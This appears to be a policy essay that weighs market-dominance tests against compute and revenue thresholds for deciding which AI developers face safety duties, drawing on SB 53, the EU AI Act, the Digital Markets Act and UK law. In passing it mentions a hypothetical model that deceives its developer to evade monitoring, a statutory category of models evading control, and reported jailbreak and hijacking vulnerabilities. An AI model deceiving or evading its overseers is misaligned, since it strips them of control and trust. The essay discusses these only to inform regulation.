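# Competition-law dominance tests as triggers for extra safety duties on AI developers

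## Why safety laws need a test for whom to cover

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Few companies do this because it takes a great deal of money, data and computing power. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study the state's governor requested, gives examples of such models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent in China. Since 2024, the European Union and three US states have passed laws that put special safety duties on these developers. Any such law needs a trigger, a legal test for which developers or models it covers.

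Safety laws today mostly use numerical thresholds to decide whom to cover, above all the amount of computation used to train a model. Competition law instead puts extra obligations on dominant firms, which in EU law are those with enough market power to act to an appreciable extent independently of competitors and customers. A safety law could borrow that test and reserve its heaviest duties for dominant AI developers.

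The usual argument against covering every developer is that a duty should match the risk a firm poses, and that a small company may lack the staff to comply. When California legislated in 2025, its legislature declared that it wanted to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". If coverage is left to officials' discretion, however, developers may not know beforehand whether they are covered, as they would with a stated trigger. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a Trump administration that is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

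### The risk and the duties

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) was the first of the state laws. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive's copy of the statute, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

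California's definition of catastrophic risk is narrow, excluding discrimination, surveillance and harm from information that anyone could find without such a model. The European Union covers more, including infrastructure disruption, violations of rights and environmental harm. But the Californian definition is broad in one respect, because it covers risk from developing, storing or using a model as well as from releasing it. A developer can therefore create a catastrophic risk under the statute before the model has any customers, which will matter for any trigger based on a firm's position among its customers.

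*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026, finds four duties in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Suppose a developer is preparing a model that has become good at virology. Its safety framework must already state which test result would count as dangerous and how the firm would respond. The firm must publish the framework, though it may black out trade secrets and security details. It must assess the risk by testing the model, for instance in a trial where biologists check whether the model can guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. To mitigate the risk, it might block certain questions for most users. In California a large developer must also publish a summary of the assessment by the time it releases the model. It must also send the state's Office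 of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

Some laws require developers to report safety incidents. Suppose the virology model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California gives the developer 15 days to report this, or 24 hours if the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final act, bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and requires the developer to publish a summary of the findings. Most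 of the frameworks also protect whistleblowers, such as an engineer who tells the authorities that the firm skipped a test.

These are mostly duties to write things down and disclose them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "very light-touch". The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a developer can publish a framework, follow it and still be unsafe, because the state laws do not guarantee that the framework is adequate.

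California's government has moved toward the objectors' position. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and give officials power to order an emergency shutdown. These recommendations are not law, but if something like them passes, a mistake about whom to cover will do more harm than it does now, both to firms the law burdens needlessly and to the public if it misses a dangerous developer.

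### Duty, trigger, and model or firm

Debates over these laws tend to confuse three questions: what a covered developer must do (the duty), what fact brings a developer under the duty (the trigger), and whether that fact concerns a single model or the firm that made it. Someone can think yearly audits are excessive and still think compute is the right way to choose which developers undergo them.

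SB 53 combines a compute threshold for models with a revenue threshold for the firm and its affiliates. A developer bears the heaviest duties only if it meets both tests, and even then its safety framework has to cover only its frontier models. A developer that meets only the compute test still has to report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. The federal blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation likewise combines a compute threshold with a test of the firm, based on whether it spent $100 million on training AI models in the past year.

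Some proposals rely more on characteristics of the firm. The criteria in a proposed initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, and more than 500 employees working on AI. The initiative also sets a capability requirement. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes a similar measure under which a new state commission would define the capability threshold.

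A trigger that attaches to the firm is called entity-based. A dominance trigger must be entity-based because firms hold market power and set prices. A legislature that adopted one would still have to say whether the duties cover all of a dominant firm's models or only those above a further threshold.

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado counts four statutes on the most capable general-purpose models. Two are in force and two take effect in 2027.

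- The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations, though the developer may rebut the presumption and the regulator may designate other models on the facts.
- California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year.
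- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses California's tests, after an amendment in March 2026 that IAPP's *The new frontier* describes as bringing the state "neatly into alignment".
- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on January 1, 2027, with its framework and audit duties following in 2028, and it too adopts the Californian thresholds, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

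None of the four uses dominance as its test. The EU act comes nearest, because an annex lets the regulator consider whether a model's reach gives it a high impact on the internal market, for example through at least 10,000 registered business users. But reach differs from market power, since a model could have 10,000 business customers who would all leave if its price rose by a tenth. The Californian initiative and the federal blueprint measure size and spending, which differ from market power for the same reason.

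### Four families of threshold

Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds into four groups by what they measure, and compare each group to an example from an older field of law. The first group covers properties of the developer, much as US workplace-safety rules exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs. The second covers the resources that go into a model, and its parallel is the clean-air permit a plant needs once it emits a set tonnage of pollutant. The third covers properties of the model itself, such as its score on a test of finding software flaws, and its parallel is the limit on lead in children's products. The fourth covers the model's impact in use, and its parallel is the EU's special regime for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

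Among the candidate tests, compute is a measure of cost, user numbers are a measure of impact, and revenue is a property of the developer. Research spending is a property of the developer if the law counts the firm's whole budget, but a measure of cost if it counts only the spending on one model.

Dominance is harder to classify. It is formally a property of the developer, but an authority establishes it from facts about customers and rivals in a relevant market (the set of products and places that customers treat as substitutes). This makes a dominance test close to a test of impact.

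A dominance test is a developer-level threshold, and Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic thresholds of that kind. They point out that small companies, such as DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models, and that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by head count. A threshold based on the size of the whole business can also cover a huge company from another industry that is only trying AI out. A dominance test would correctly exclude that company, since a retailer with enormous sales has no market power in AI models. But it would also miss a small newcomer with a dangerous model, which would almost by definition not be dominant.

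They also ask when anyone can know the quantity, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but test results exist only once there is a model to test, and impact appears only after release. This timing limits what a law can demand. It makes little sense, for example, to require care over training data from a developer who learns after deployment that the law applied. Dominance can be measured only late in this sequence because it depends on customers' behavior.

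A dominance test may do better at letting outsiders check which developers are covered. An earlier New York law on AI let each firm decide for itself whether it was in scope, and research found widespread "null compliance". Under a dominance test, a formal finding would replace the developer's own judgment, but the safety duties would not apply until that finding was made.

They generally advise picking a threshold that matches the purpose of the law. Tests of the model suit a law concerned that a model could help someone build a weapon, while a measure of impact suits one concerned that much of society depends on one supplier. Dominance fits the concern about dependence much better than the one about weapons, and the state laws are mainly about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

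### Catching too few and too many

A trigger for safety duties can miss developers who pose the risk (under-inclusion) or catch developers who do not (over-inclusion). Suppose ten companies train general-purpose models, and four of them have a model that could cause a catastrophe. The trigger catches five companies, three of the dangerous four and two of the harmless six, so it is under-inclusive by one company and over-inclusive by two. If a higher threshold catches only two companies, both dangerous, the law no longer covers any harmless companies but misses two dangerous ones. If a lower threshold catches eight, it may cover all four dangerous companies, together with four harmless ones. Moving the threshold therefore reduces one error by increasing the other. To reduce both, the law needs a measure that ranks the dangerous four nearer the top.

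Over-inclusion and under-inclusion are not equally harmful. Maldonado calls over-inclusion "a compliance tax" and adds that it makes an exceptional regime less targeted. Under-inclusion leaves a potentially catastrophic system outside the only rules written for it. When the duty is to publish a document, it seems reasonable to accept a good deal of over-inclusion to miss fewer dangerous developers. The balance is less clear for audits and shutdown orders.

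Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's compute threshold, although US government testing had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than comparable OpenAI and Anthropic models. In hijacking, an attacker redirects a model that is working for someone else, and in jailbreaking, a user gets a model to ignore its safeguards. This case suggests that the threshold may cover too few models, but it does not prove it, because weak safeguards do not by themselves make a model capable of causing a catastrophe.

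### The argument for a dominance trigger

Dominance might be a better measure than a compute threshold, mainly because it is relative. A compute threshold stays fixed until legislators amend the law, even as training methods change. A dominance test compares a firm with its current rivals, so it would not need a new number each time the technology changed. The test also applies to the firm rather than to a model, so a developer could not avoid the duties by training its next model just below a threshold. Competition authorities already know how to apply dominance tests, though not to AI.

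To get from these attractions to a law, an advocate needs four premises:

1. A regulator can identify a dominant AI developer.
2. The regulator can do so in time, before the developer trains or releases the models that the duties are for.
3. The developer cannot easily escape the label.
4. The dominant developers are the ones who could cause a catastrophe.

A dominance test for safety duties could fail in separate ways. If several developers compete closely and customers switch freely among them, none may be dominant, and the law would then cover nobody, however dangerous the models. If one developer is dominant but the authority takes years to find that it is, the duties will come too late for the models they were meant to cover. A firm might also escape the duties by selling through a partner, or by persuading the authority that the relevant market is wider than it first thought, which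 would shrink the firm's share.

The premise about catastrophe combines two independent claims. The trigger avoids over-inclusion only if every dominant developer is dangerous, and it avoids under-inclusion only if every dangerous developer is dominant. Under-inclusion is the likelier problem, because a model can remain dangerous after its developer loses market share. Toner and Fist, summing up a series of expert workshops in 2023, distinguish two meanings of "frontier". A frontier model may be one at or beyond the current cutting edge, which moves as the field advances, or any model above a certain level of risk, in which case models far behind the state of the art will eventually qualify. A dominance test can at best track the first meaning, and even then it would measure success with customers, which may not match capability. A model that could help build a weapon this year could still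 do so in three years, when its developer may have only a small share of the market. California's legislature acknowledged this problem in SB 53, where it found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that new legislation might then be necessary.

A dominance test can also leave a gap before a model is released. Americans for Responsible Innovation cite evidence that models in internal use can reach dangerous capability thresholds before the public has access to them. At that stage the model has no outside customers, so it may not have added to its developer's market power, which is what a dominance test measures.

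## What dominance means and how it becomes a legal status

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a firm from abusing a dominant position. A competition authority first defines the relevant market, then assesses the firm's power in it, and then examines whether the firm abused that power. A safety law triggered by dominance would need only the first two steps, because the extra duties would apply to any dominant developer, whether or not it had abused its position.

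### Drawing the relevant market

An authority has to define a market before it can calculate a company's share of it. A company might sell 80 percent of a country's bananas but only 10 percent of its fruit. Its market power depends on whether banana buyers would pay a higher price or switch to apples.

Authorities define the relevant market using a thought experiment called the hypothetical monopolist test. The authority starts with the narrowest group of products that includes the firm's own and imagines that a single company controls them all. It then asks whether that company would profit from a lasting price rise of 5 to 10 percent if all other prices stayed the same. If the rise would lose money because too many customers would switch to products outside the group, those products are holding the price down, so the authority adds the closest substitute and repeats the test. The relevant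 product market is the smallest group for which the rise would be profitable. The authority uses the same reasoning to decide whether the market is a city, a country or the world.

Suppose the imagined monopolist sells a software subscription for €20 a month to a million people, and each subscriber costs €12 to serve. It earns €8 from each, or €8 million a month. If it raises the price by 10 percent to €22, it earns €10 from each subscriber, so it needs only 800,000 of them to earn the same €8 million. The price rise pays if fewer than 200,000 people leave. In general, the break-even loss of customers is

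t / (t + m),

where t is the price rise and m the profit margin, both as fractions of the original price. Here that is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.40), or 20 percent. If surveys suggest that 30 percent would leave for a rival kind of software, the market has to include that software too.

The break-even loss depends heavily on the margin. If each subscriber cost only €2 to serve, the margin would be 90 percent and the break-even loss would fall to 10 percent, because the company would lose more profit with each departing customer. The same customer behavior can therefore lead to a wider market definition for a product that is cheap to serve.

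Authorities seldom have the data to run this calculation exactly, and they often rely on surveys, customers' past switching and the firm's internal documents. In *United Brands* (1978), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that bananas were a market separate from other fresh fruit. It relied partly on the fruit's characteristics, including that the very young, the old and the sick can eat bananas easily all year round.

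The test doesn't work for free products, because a 10 percent increase on a price of zero is still zero. Authorities instead ask whether users would put up with a small but lasting fall in quality. For a free messaging app, that might mean more advertising, weaker privacy or slower delivery. If users would accept this, the app faces little competition from outside the group. But quality has no natural unit, and nobody can say what a 5 percent loss of privacy is. In its 2022 *Google Android* judgment, the EU's General Court, which hears challenges to European Commission decisions, accepted the quality version of the test. It held that the Commission, the EU's executive and main competition authority, did not have to fix a precise amount of deterioration beforehand. The ruling makes the test usable for free services, but it leaves firms with much to dispute.

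Another difficulty, the cellophane fallacy, is named after a 1956 US case. The Supreme Court found that du Pont, which made about three quarters of the cellophane sold in the United States, had no monopoly, because buyers would switch to other wrapping materials if the price rose. Economists have criticized the reasoning ever since. A monopolist raises its price until customers begin to leave, so a further rise will look unprofitable however much power the firm has. In a dominance case, the authority should therefore ask whether a rise from the competitive price would be profitable, though it can only estimate that price.

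### Measuring power inside the market

The EU definition of dominance comes from *United Brands*, where the Court of Justice described a dominant firm as one that can act independently enough of its competitors and customers to prevent effective competition. A dominant firm need not be a monopoly. In *Hoffmann-La Roche* (1979), the court held that such a firm may still face some competition, so long as it can largely disregard that competition without harming itself.

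Assessments of dominance usually start with market share. *Hoffmann-La Roche* established that very large shares are in themselves evidence of dominance, barring exceptional circumstances. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, describes this as a presumption that the Commission must still build a decision around and that the firm can rebut under the ordinary rules of evidence. In *AKZO* (1991), the Court of Justice applied the presumption to a share of 50 percent.

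Below 50 percent, the authority needs evidence beyond market share. The EU courts upheld findings of dominance against United Brands, which had a share of only 40 to 45 percent but was several times larger than its nearest rival, and against British Airways, which had 39.7 percent of the UK market for travel agents' services to airlines. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) replaced a 2008 guidance paper in October 2026. A note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies* (2026), explains that under the new guidelines dominance is generally unlikely below 40 percent, though the Commission can still find it at lower shares, with particular attention to digital and platform markets. A note by another law firm, White & Case, *European Commission softens its presumption-based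 approach in its final guidelines*, calls this a "soft safe harbor".

A large market share gives a firm little power if rivals can quickly take it away, so the authority also examines barriers to entry and expansion. These include patents, licenses, exclusive access to a raw material or data, customers' switching costs, and investments that a failed entrant could not recover. United Brands, for example, had its own plantations, a refrigerated fleet and a famous brand, which a newcomer would have struggled to match.

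Buyers may also have bargaining power. A supermarket chain that takes a third of a producer's output might resist a price rise by threatening to buy elsewhere, finance a new supplier or make the product itself. Such threats protect competition only if they restrain the producer across the market. If the chain negotiates a good price for itself but small shops have to pay more, the producer may still be dominant.

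Even a very large market share can be weak evidence of dominance in a young industry. When Microsoft bought Skype in 2011, the two companies together had 80 to 90 percent of consumer video calls on Windows computers, on the narrowest definition of the market. The Commission cleared the purchase and the General Court upheld that decision in 2013, reasoning that large shares may not last in a new sector with short innovation cycles. The legal question in merger cases differs from the one under Article 102, but a developer contesting a finding of dominance in a fast-changing market could use the same reasoning.

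### Concentration and collective dominance

Authorities also measure how concentrated a whole market is, most often with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each firm's percentage share and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

If four firms hold 50, 25, 15 and 10 percent of a market, the index is 2,500 + 625 + 225 + 100 = 3,450. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The index is most useful for mergers, because it shows how much a deal would change market concentration. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, the index would rise by 300, to 3,750.

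However, the index cannot identify a dominant firm. A market with four equal firms scores 2,500, and a market in which one firm has 50 percent and fifty others have 1 percent each scores 2,550. Yet the presumption of dominance from *AKZO* applies to the largest firm in the second market and to no firm in the first. If a safety law used the index as its trigger, regulators could tell that a market was concentrated but not which developers to cover.

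Under EU law, several firms can be dominant together even without an agreement between them, so a market of near-equals can sometimes meet the test. The General Court set out three conditions in *Airtours* (2002), a merger case about package holidays, and later applied them under Article 102. First, each firm must be able to see what the others are doing, so that it notices when one departs from their common policy. Second, the group must be able to punish a firm that does, for example with a price war, so that following the policy remains worthwhile. Third, outside rivals and customers must be unable to undermine the policy.

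Collective dominance could in principle bring several leading AI developers under a safety law at once, but only if they hold back from competing with each other. Three developers that undercut one another every month are not collectively dominant, whatever their combined market share. In *Airtours* itself, the court annulled the Commission's decision for lack of proof.

### What a dominant firm owes

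EU law does not prohibit dominance. In *Michelin* (1983), the Court of Justice said that finding a firm dominant is not a criticism of it, but that a dominant firm has a special responsibility not to let its conduct impair genuine competition. In practice, a dominant firm is barred from some conduct that is legal for its smaller rivals.

In *AKZO*, for example, the court held that a dominant firm abuses its position if it sells below its average variable cost, the part of cost that changes with output. A price above that level but below the firm's average total cost is an abuse if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. A small entrant could charge the same price for the same reason and break no rule. The special responsibility resembles the extra safety duties in that whether conduct is lawful depends on who the firm is. But their purposes differ, because competition law restrains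 conduct that harms competition, and nothing in the case law requires a dominant firm to test a product for danger or publish a safety plan.

US law makes a similar distinction but gives less weight to status. *United States v. Grinnell* (1966) concerned a company that, with its affiliates, had 87 percent of the national business in accredited central-station alarms. The Supreme Court held that the offense of monopolization requires both monopoly power in the relevant market and the willful acquisition or maintenance of that power. Growth through a superior product, business skill or historical accident does not meet the second requirement. The Court had said in 1920 that mere size is not an offense, and in 2004 it added that a lawful monopolist may charge monopoly prices.

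American courts also tend to look for larger shares. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90 percent of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60 or 64 percent was doubtful, and that 33 percent was certainly too little. Later courts have varied, but a firm with a 45 percent share is much more likely to be found dominant under EU law than to be found a monopolist in an American court. A US safety law that borrowed the phrase "monopoly power" would probably cover fewer developers than an EU law that used the word "dominance".

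In both Europe and the United States, findings of dominance normally arise in a case about particular conduct. In the *Coca-Cola* cases of 2000, the General Court held that an earlier Commission finding of dominance does not bind the Commission, which must define the market and analyze competition afresh each time. So there is no official register of dominant firms for a safety regulator to use. A firm has to judge for itself whether it is dominant, and it may learn that it was wrong only when it loses a case. If dominance is to trigger duties that a developer must perform before releasing a model, a legislature would need some way to declare dominance without waiting for an abuse.

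### Significant market power in telecoms

For more than twenty years, EU law has let national regulators impose standing duties on telephone and internet network operators with "significant market power". It does so because the former state telephone companies owned lines into nearly every home, and new entrants could not reach customers without them.

Originally, under a 1997 directive, regulators presumed that an operator had significant market power if it held more than 25 percent of a telecoms market. In 2002 the EU replaced this threshold with a definition borrowed from *United Brands*, and the European Electronic Communications Code of 2018 kept that definition. An operator now has significant market power if, alone or jointly with others, it holds a position equivalent to dominance.

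The regulator does not analyze every market. It first checks whether a market deserves regulation in advance at all, which requires three things together:

- high and lasting barriers to entry
- a market structure that does not tend toward effective competition within the relevant period, even allowing for competition from other networks
- the insufficiency of competition law alone to deal with the problem.

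If the market passes, the regulator looks for an operator with significant market power and must impose at least one suitable duty on it. For example, if one company owns the only fiber network in a region, the regulator might make it rent lines to rivals, offer them all the same terms, keep separate accounts for its network, and charge prices related to cost. The regulator sends its draft decision to the Commission and other national regulators, and the Commission can block a market definition or designation it considers incompatible with EU law. The regulator then has to repeat the analysis, generally within five years, and lift the duties if the market has become competitive.

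EU telecoms regulation is the closest precedent for a dominance-based safety trigger. It lets an authority find a company dominant by assessing how the market is likely to develop, without accusing the company of abuse, and impose duties on that basis. The European Commission has also cut its list of markets that regulators should presume to need such analysis from 18 in 2003 to 2 in 2020, which suggests that such a status need not be permanent.

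But telecoms regulators had advantages that an AI safety regulator would lack. They dealt with physical networks whose locations and costs they could measure, in markets that changed slowly, and they supervised the same companies year after year. The duties they imposed also followed from the finding of dominance. A company owes its rivals access because they depend on its lines, and the reason for the duty ends when the dependence does. A duty to assess whether a model could help someone make a weapon has no such connection to market power.

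### Why the Digital Markets Act uses numbers

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), in force since November 2022, uses a different model for online platforms than the EU uses for telecoms. It places duties on gatekeepers, firms whose platforms are important gateways between businesses and users. It applies to a list of "core platform services", including search engines, social networks, app stores, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. Gatekeepers must, for example, let users move their data elsewhere, and they can face fines of up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover for not complying.

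A firm qualifies as a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions in words. ICLE's *Clouded Judgment*, a brief from a law and economics think tank that opposes the recent cloud designations, sets out how the act attaches a rebuttable presumption to each:

| Condition | Numbers that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same service in at least three member states |
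| An important gateway for businesses to reach users | In the EU, 45 million or more end users active each month, and 10,000 or more business users active each year |
| An entrenched and durable position | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three financial years |

A firm that meets the numerical thresholds has to notify the Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. Neither has to define a relevant market, calculate a market share or assess the effect of a hypothetical price rise. By April 2026, there were seven gatekeepers with a total of 23 services, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026). Under the older dominance test, the Commission would have needed a separate market analysis for each service.

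The main reason for the change was dissatisfaction with Article 102. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) argues that case-by-case enforcement would have cost companies and authorities more and taken significantly longer to achieve the same results, "if at all possible". The Commission is judging its own law here, and no one can observe what would have happened without it. But defenders of the act outside the Commission make the same argument, and ICLE, a critic, reports it as the central rationale for avoiding case-by-case analysis.

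A company can also tell more easily whether it meets a numerical threshold, because it can check its turnover and count its users but can only guess how an authority will define its market. Numerical thresholds can also shift the burden of proof. The Commission must establish dominance under Article 102, whereas under the DMA it can presume that a firm meeting the thresholds is a gatekeeper, and the firm must rebut that presumption.

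In the act's recitals, the EU legislature also noted that gatekeepers are not necessarily dominant in the competition-law sense. A platform might have a modest share of a broadly drawn market even though thousands of businesses depend on it. The legislature told the Commission to disregard economic arguments about market definition when a firm contests its designation. Dominance findings would have been slow, and some of the firms the legislature meant to cover might not have been found dominant.

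ICLE recounts that Damien Geradin, who supported the act, warned that the draft criteria could catch large firms that controlled no real gateway, and that Pinar Akman thought the criteria were a poor approximation of the competitive concern. Schrepel and Godefroy de Boiscuillé argue that the act achieves the same outcomes as Article 102 with less evidence. If they are right, the numerical thresholds are a way to regulate market power without proving it, and people will disagree about whether that is the act's purpose or a defect.

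Numerical thresholds did not remove every argument about boundaries, because someone still has to decide what counts as one service before counting its users. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists a pending challenge in which Apple disputes the Commission's treatment of its App Store as a single service. This question is narrower than market definition, but it can likewise affect whether a threshold is met, since splitting a service into several parts leaves fewer users in each.

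In telecoms, the EU replaced a presumption based on a 25 percent market share with a finding of dominance, partly to reduce regulation as competition grew. It made the opposite change for platforms, replacing dominance findings with numerical thresholds because it thought such findings took too long to protect competition.

### Correcting the numbers: Apple Ads and Apple Maps

Any fixed threshold will catch some firms it was not meant for. The DMA lets a firm above its thresholds submit a rebuttal with arguments that "manifestly call into question" the presumptions. Commission staff count 15 rebuttal requests up to April 2026. The Commission accepted seven outright, rejected three and opened further investigations into five. The successful rebuttals include those for Gmail and Outlook.com, which run on open email standards, so a business can reach their users without having an account there.

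For example, on November 27, 2025, Apple notified the Commission that its advertising service, Apple Ads, and its map service, Apple Maps, had reached the thresholds, and submitted a rebuttal at the same time. On February 5, 2026, the Commission agreed with Apple that neither service should be designated. Its announcement, *Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated* (2026), gives two of the reasons: Europeans use Apple Maps relatively little overall, and Apple Ads has a very limited scale in online advertising in the EU.

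Both reasons are relative. More than 45 million monthly users is a large number that looks small only beside the use of other map services. The Commission compared Apple with its rivals, which is the central idea of a dominance test, though it did not calculate a formal share of a relevant market. It used the numbers for the initial sorting, then corrected the result with something like an assessment of market position.

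How easily a firm can rebut the presumption depends on the standard of proof. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, argued in court that it should not have been designated a gatekeeper because it was a challenger to established social networks. The General Court upheld the designation in 2024, requiring rebuttal arguments to have a "high degree of plausibility". ByteDance appealed. Courthouse News reported that, at the hearing, ByteDance's lawyers said a law aimed at entrenched firms was being applied to fast-growing challengers, while the Commission replied that TikTok's rapid growth was exactly why the law should apply.

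In October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi proposed, in a non-binding opinion, that the Court of Justice dismiss the appeal. Biondi wrote that a firm's arguments must be "genuinely compelling", but also that the Commission must open an investigation if they are. Schrepel finds that Article 102 takes the opposite position on who bears the burden, how strong the evidence must be, when the firm can submit it, and what the authority must do with it. A company can bring new evidence before the General Court when it contests a finding of dominance, but must submit all its evidence with the notification when it contests its gatekeeper status.

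Courts can also overturn designations that rely on judgment. In June 2026, the General Court annulled Meta's designation for Facebook Marketplace, which the Commission had already removed from its list, and upheld the one for Messenger, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Markets Act* (2026).

### Covering firms below the numbers: the cloud cases

Fixed thresholds also miss some firms, so the DMA allows qualitative designation, in which the Commission can designate a firm below the thresholds after a market investigation. The Commission cannot rely on a presumption in these cases and must prove each of the three conditions with evidence.

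The Commission used this power in April 2024 for iPadOS, the operating system of Apple's tablets. That case was fairly easy because, as ICLE notes, Apple exceeded the business-user threshold about elevenfold, and its end users were close to the threshold and likely to increase. Cloud computing was harder because the test was designed around millions of individual users, whereas Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure rent computing power and storage to other companies. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) cites Bloomberg's explanation that individual users are difficult to count because most of the business consists of contracts with enterprises.

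In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. It gave its preliminary view in June 2026 in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), citing investments that had outpaced competitors', entrenched user bases, and the difficulty and cost of switching away. It also said the companies' AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud provider. On December 8, 2026, it designated both services, according to its *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026). They are the first cloud services designated under the act and have six months to comply.

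Much of this evidence would also be relevant in a dominance case. Switching costs make it harder for rivals to expand, and a lead held for nearly two decades suggests that competitors have had trouble eroding it. But the firms' market shares would make a finding of dominance difficult. Kirkwood gives AWS about 28 percent of the worldwide market, Azure 21 percent and Google Cloud 14 percent. All are well below 40 percent, the level under which the Commission's guidelines treat dominance as generally unlikely. These shares are global, and a narrower market could produce higher ones. On these figures, though, the Commission has placed standing duties on two firms that an ordinary dominance test might well have left out.

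Between the preliminary view and the final decisions, ICLE argued that the Commission was confusing a gatekeeper with a big company. It said a gateway must stand between businesses and their customers, as an app store does, whereas a shop that runs its website on AWS does not reach shoppers through AWS in any way they notice. ICLE added that businesses depend on electricity and payroll software too, which nobody would call gateways. It also argued that the position is not entrenched, because quality-adjusted prices have fallen, many customers use several clouds, and switching has become cheaper.

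The Commission has a good reply to part of this in the text of the act, which lists cloud computing among the services that can qualify. ICLE accepts that cloud providers are eligible. Listing cloud computing would serve little purpose if a gateway always required direct contact with consumers. The two sides disagree about the facts on entrenchment. Kirkwood reports that the Commission found that proprietary technical features make it difficult for customers to leave, and that it expects investment in AI to strengthen the existing structure. ICLE's objection that each service must qualify individually seems harder to dismiss, because arguments about the two firms' combined position come close to alleging collective dominance without meeting its conditions.

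The European Commission regards the arrangement as a success, and in its *DMA Review* it announced that it would keep both the numerical thresholds and the qualitative route unchanged. Its staff describe rebuttal as a correction for over-inclusion and qualitative designation as a correction for under-inclusion, two errors that any safety trigger also has to balance. The act also lets the Commission impose lighter duties on a firm that does not yet have an entrenched position but foreseeably will, though the Commission has not yet used that power.

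### Strategic market status in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom uses a test that falls between a dominance test and numerical thresholds. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a firm "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity, such as general internet search. The firm must have substantial and entrenched market power in that activity, and a position of strategic significance. A firm has strategic significance if, for example, it is very large in the activity, many other businesses depend on the activity, or the firm can use its position to extend its power into other activities.

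The act also has a financial threshold. The CMA can designate a firm only if its group's turnover exceeds £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. Unlike the thresholds in the DMA, this one creates no presumption that a firm above it should be designated, and such a firm owes nothing until the CMA has investigated. Firms below the threshold know they cannot be designated, and the CMA chooses among the rest by assessing market power.

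That assessment covers at least the next five years, and a designation normally lasts for five. The CMA does not have to define a formal relevant market, which is one of the most disputed steps in a dominance case, but it still has to consider which alternatives limit the firm's power. It can then write conduct requirements specific to the designated firm, whereas the DMA applies largely the same obligations to every gatekeeper. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google in general search, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms.

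In July 2025, an inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider AWS and Microsoft for strategic market status in cloud computing. According to ICLE, the CMA examined the same two firms on a fuller record than the Commission had, and concluded that voluntary commitments would be more proportionate than designation. ICLE treats this as evidence against the EU's decision, but it is weaker evidence about whether the firms have market power, because the CMA may decline to designate a firm that meets the legal conditions. If a safety law gave its authority the same discretion, a dominant developer would not face the extra duties whenever the authority preferred to negotiate.

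## Compute thresholds

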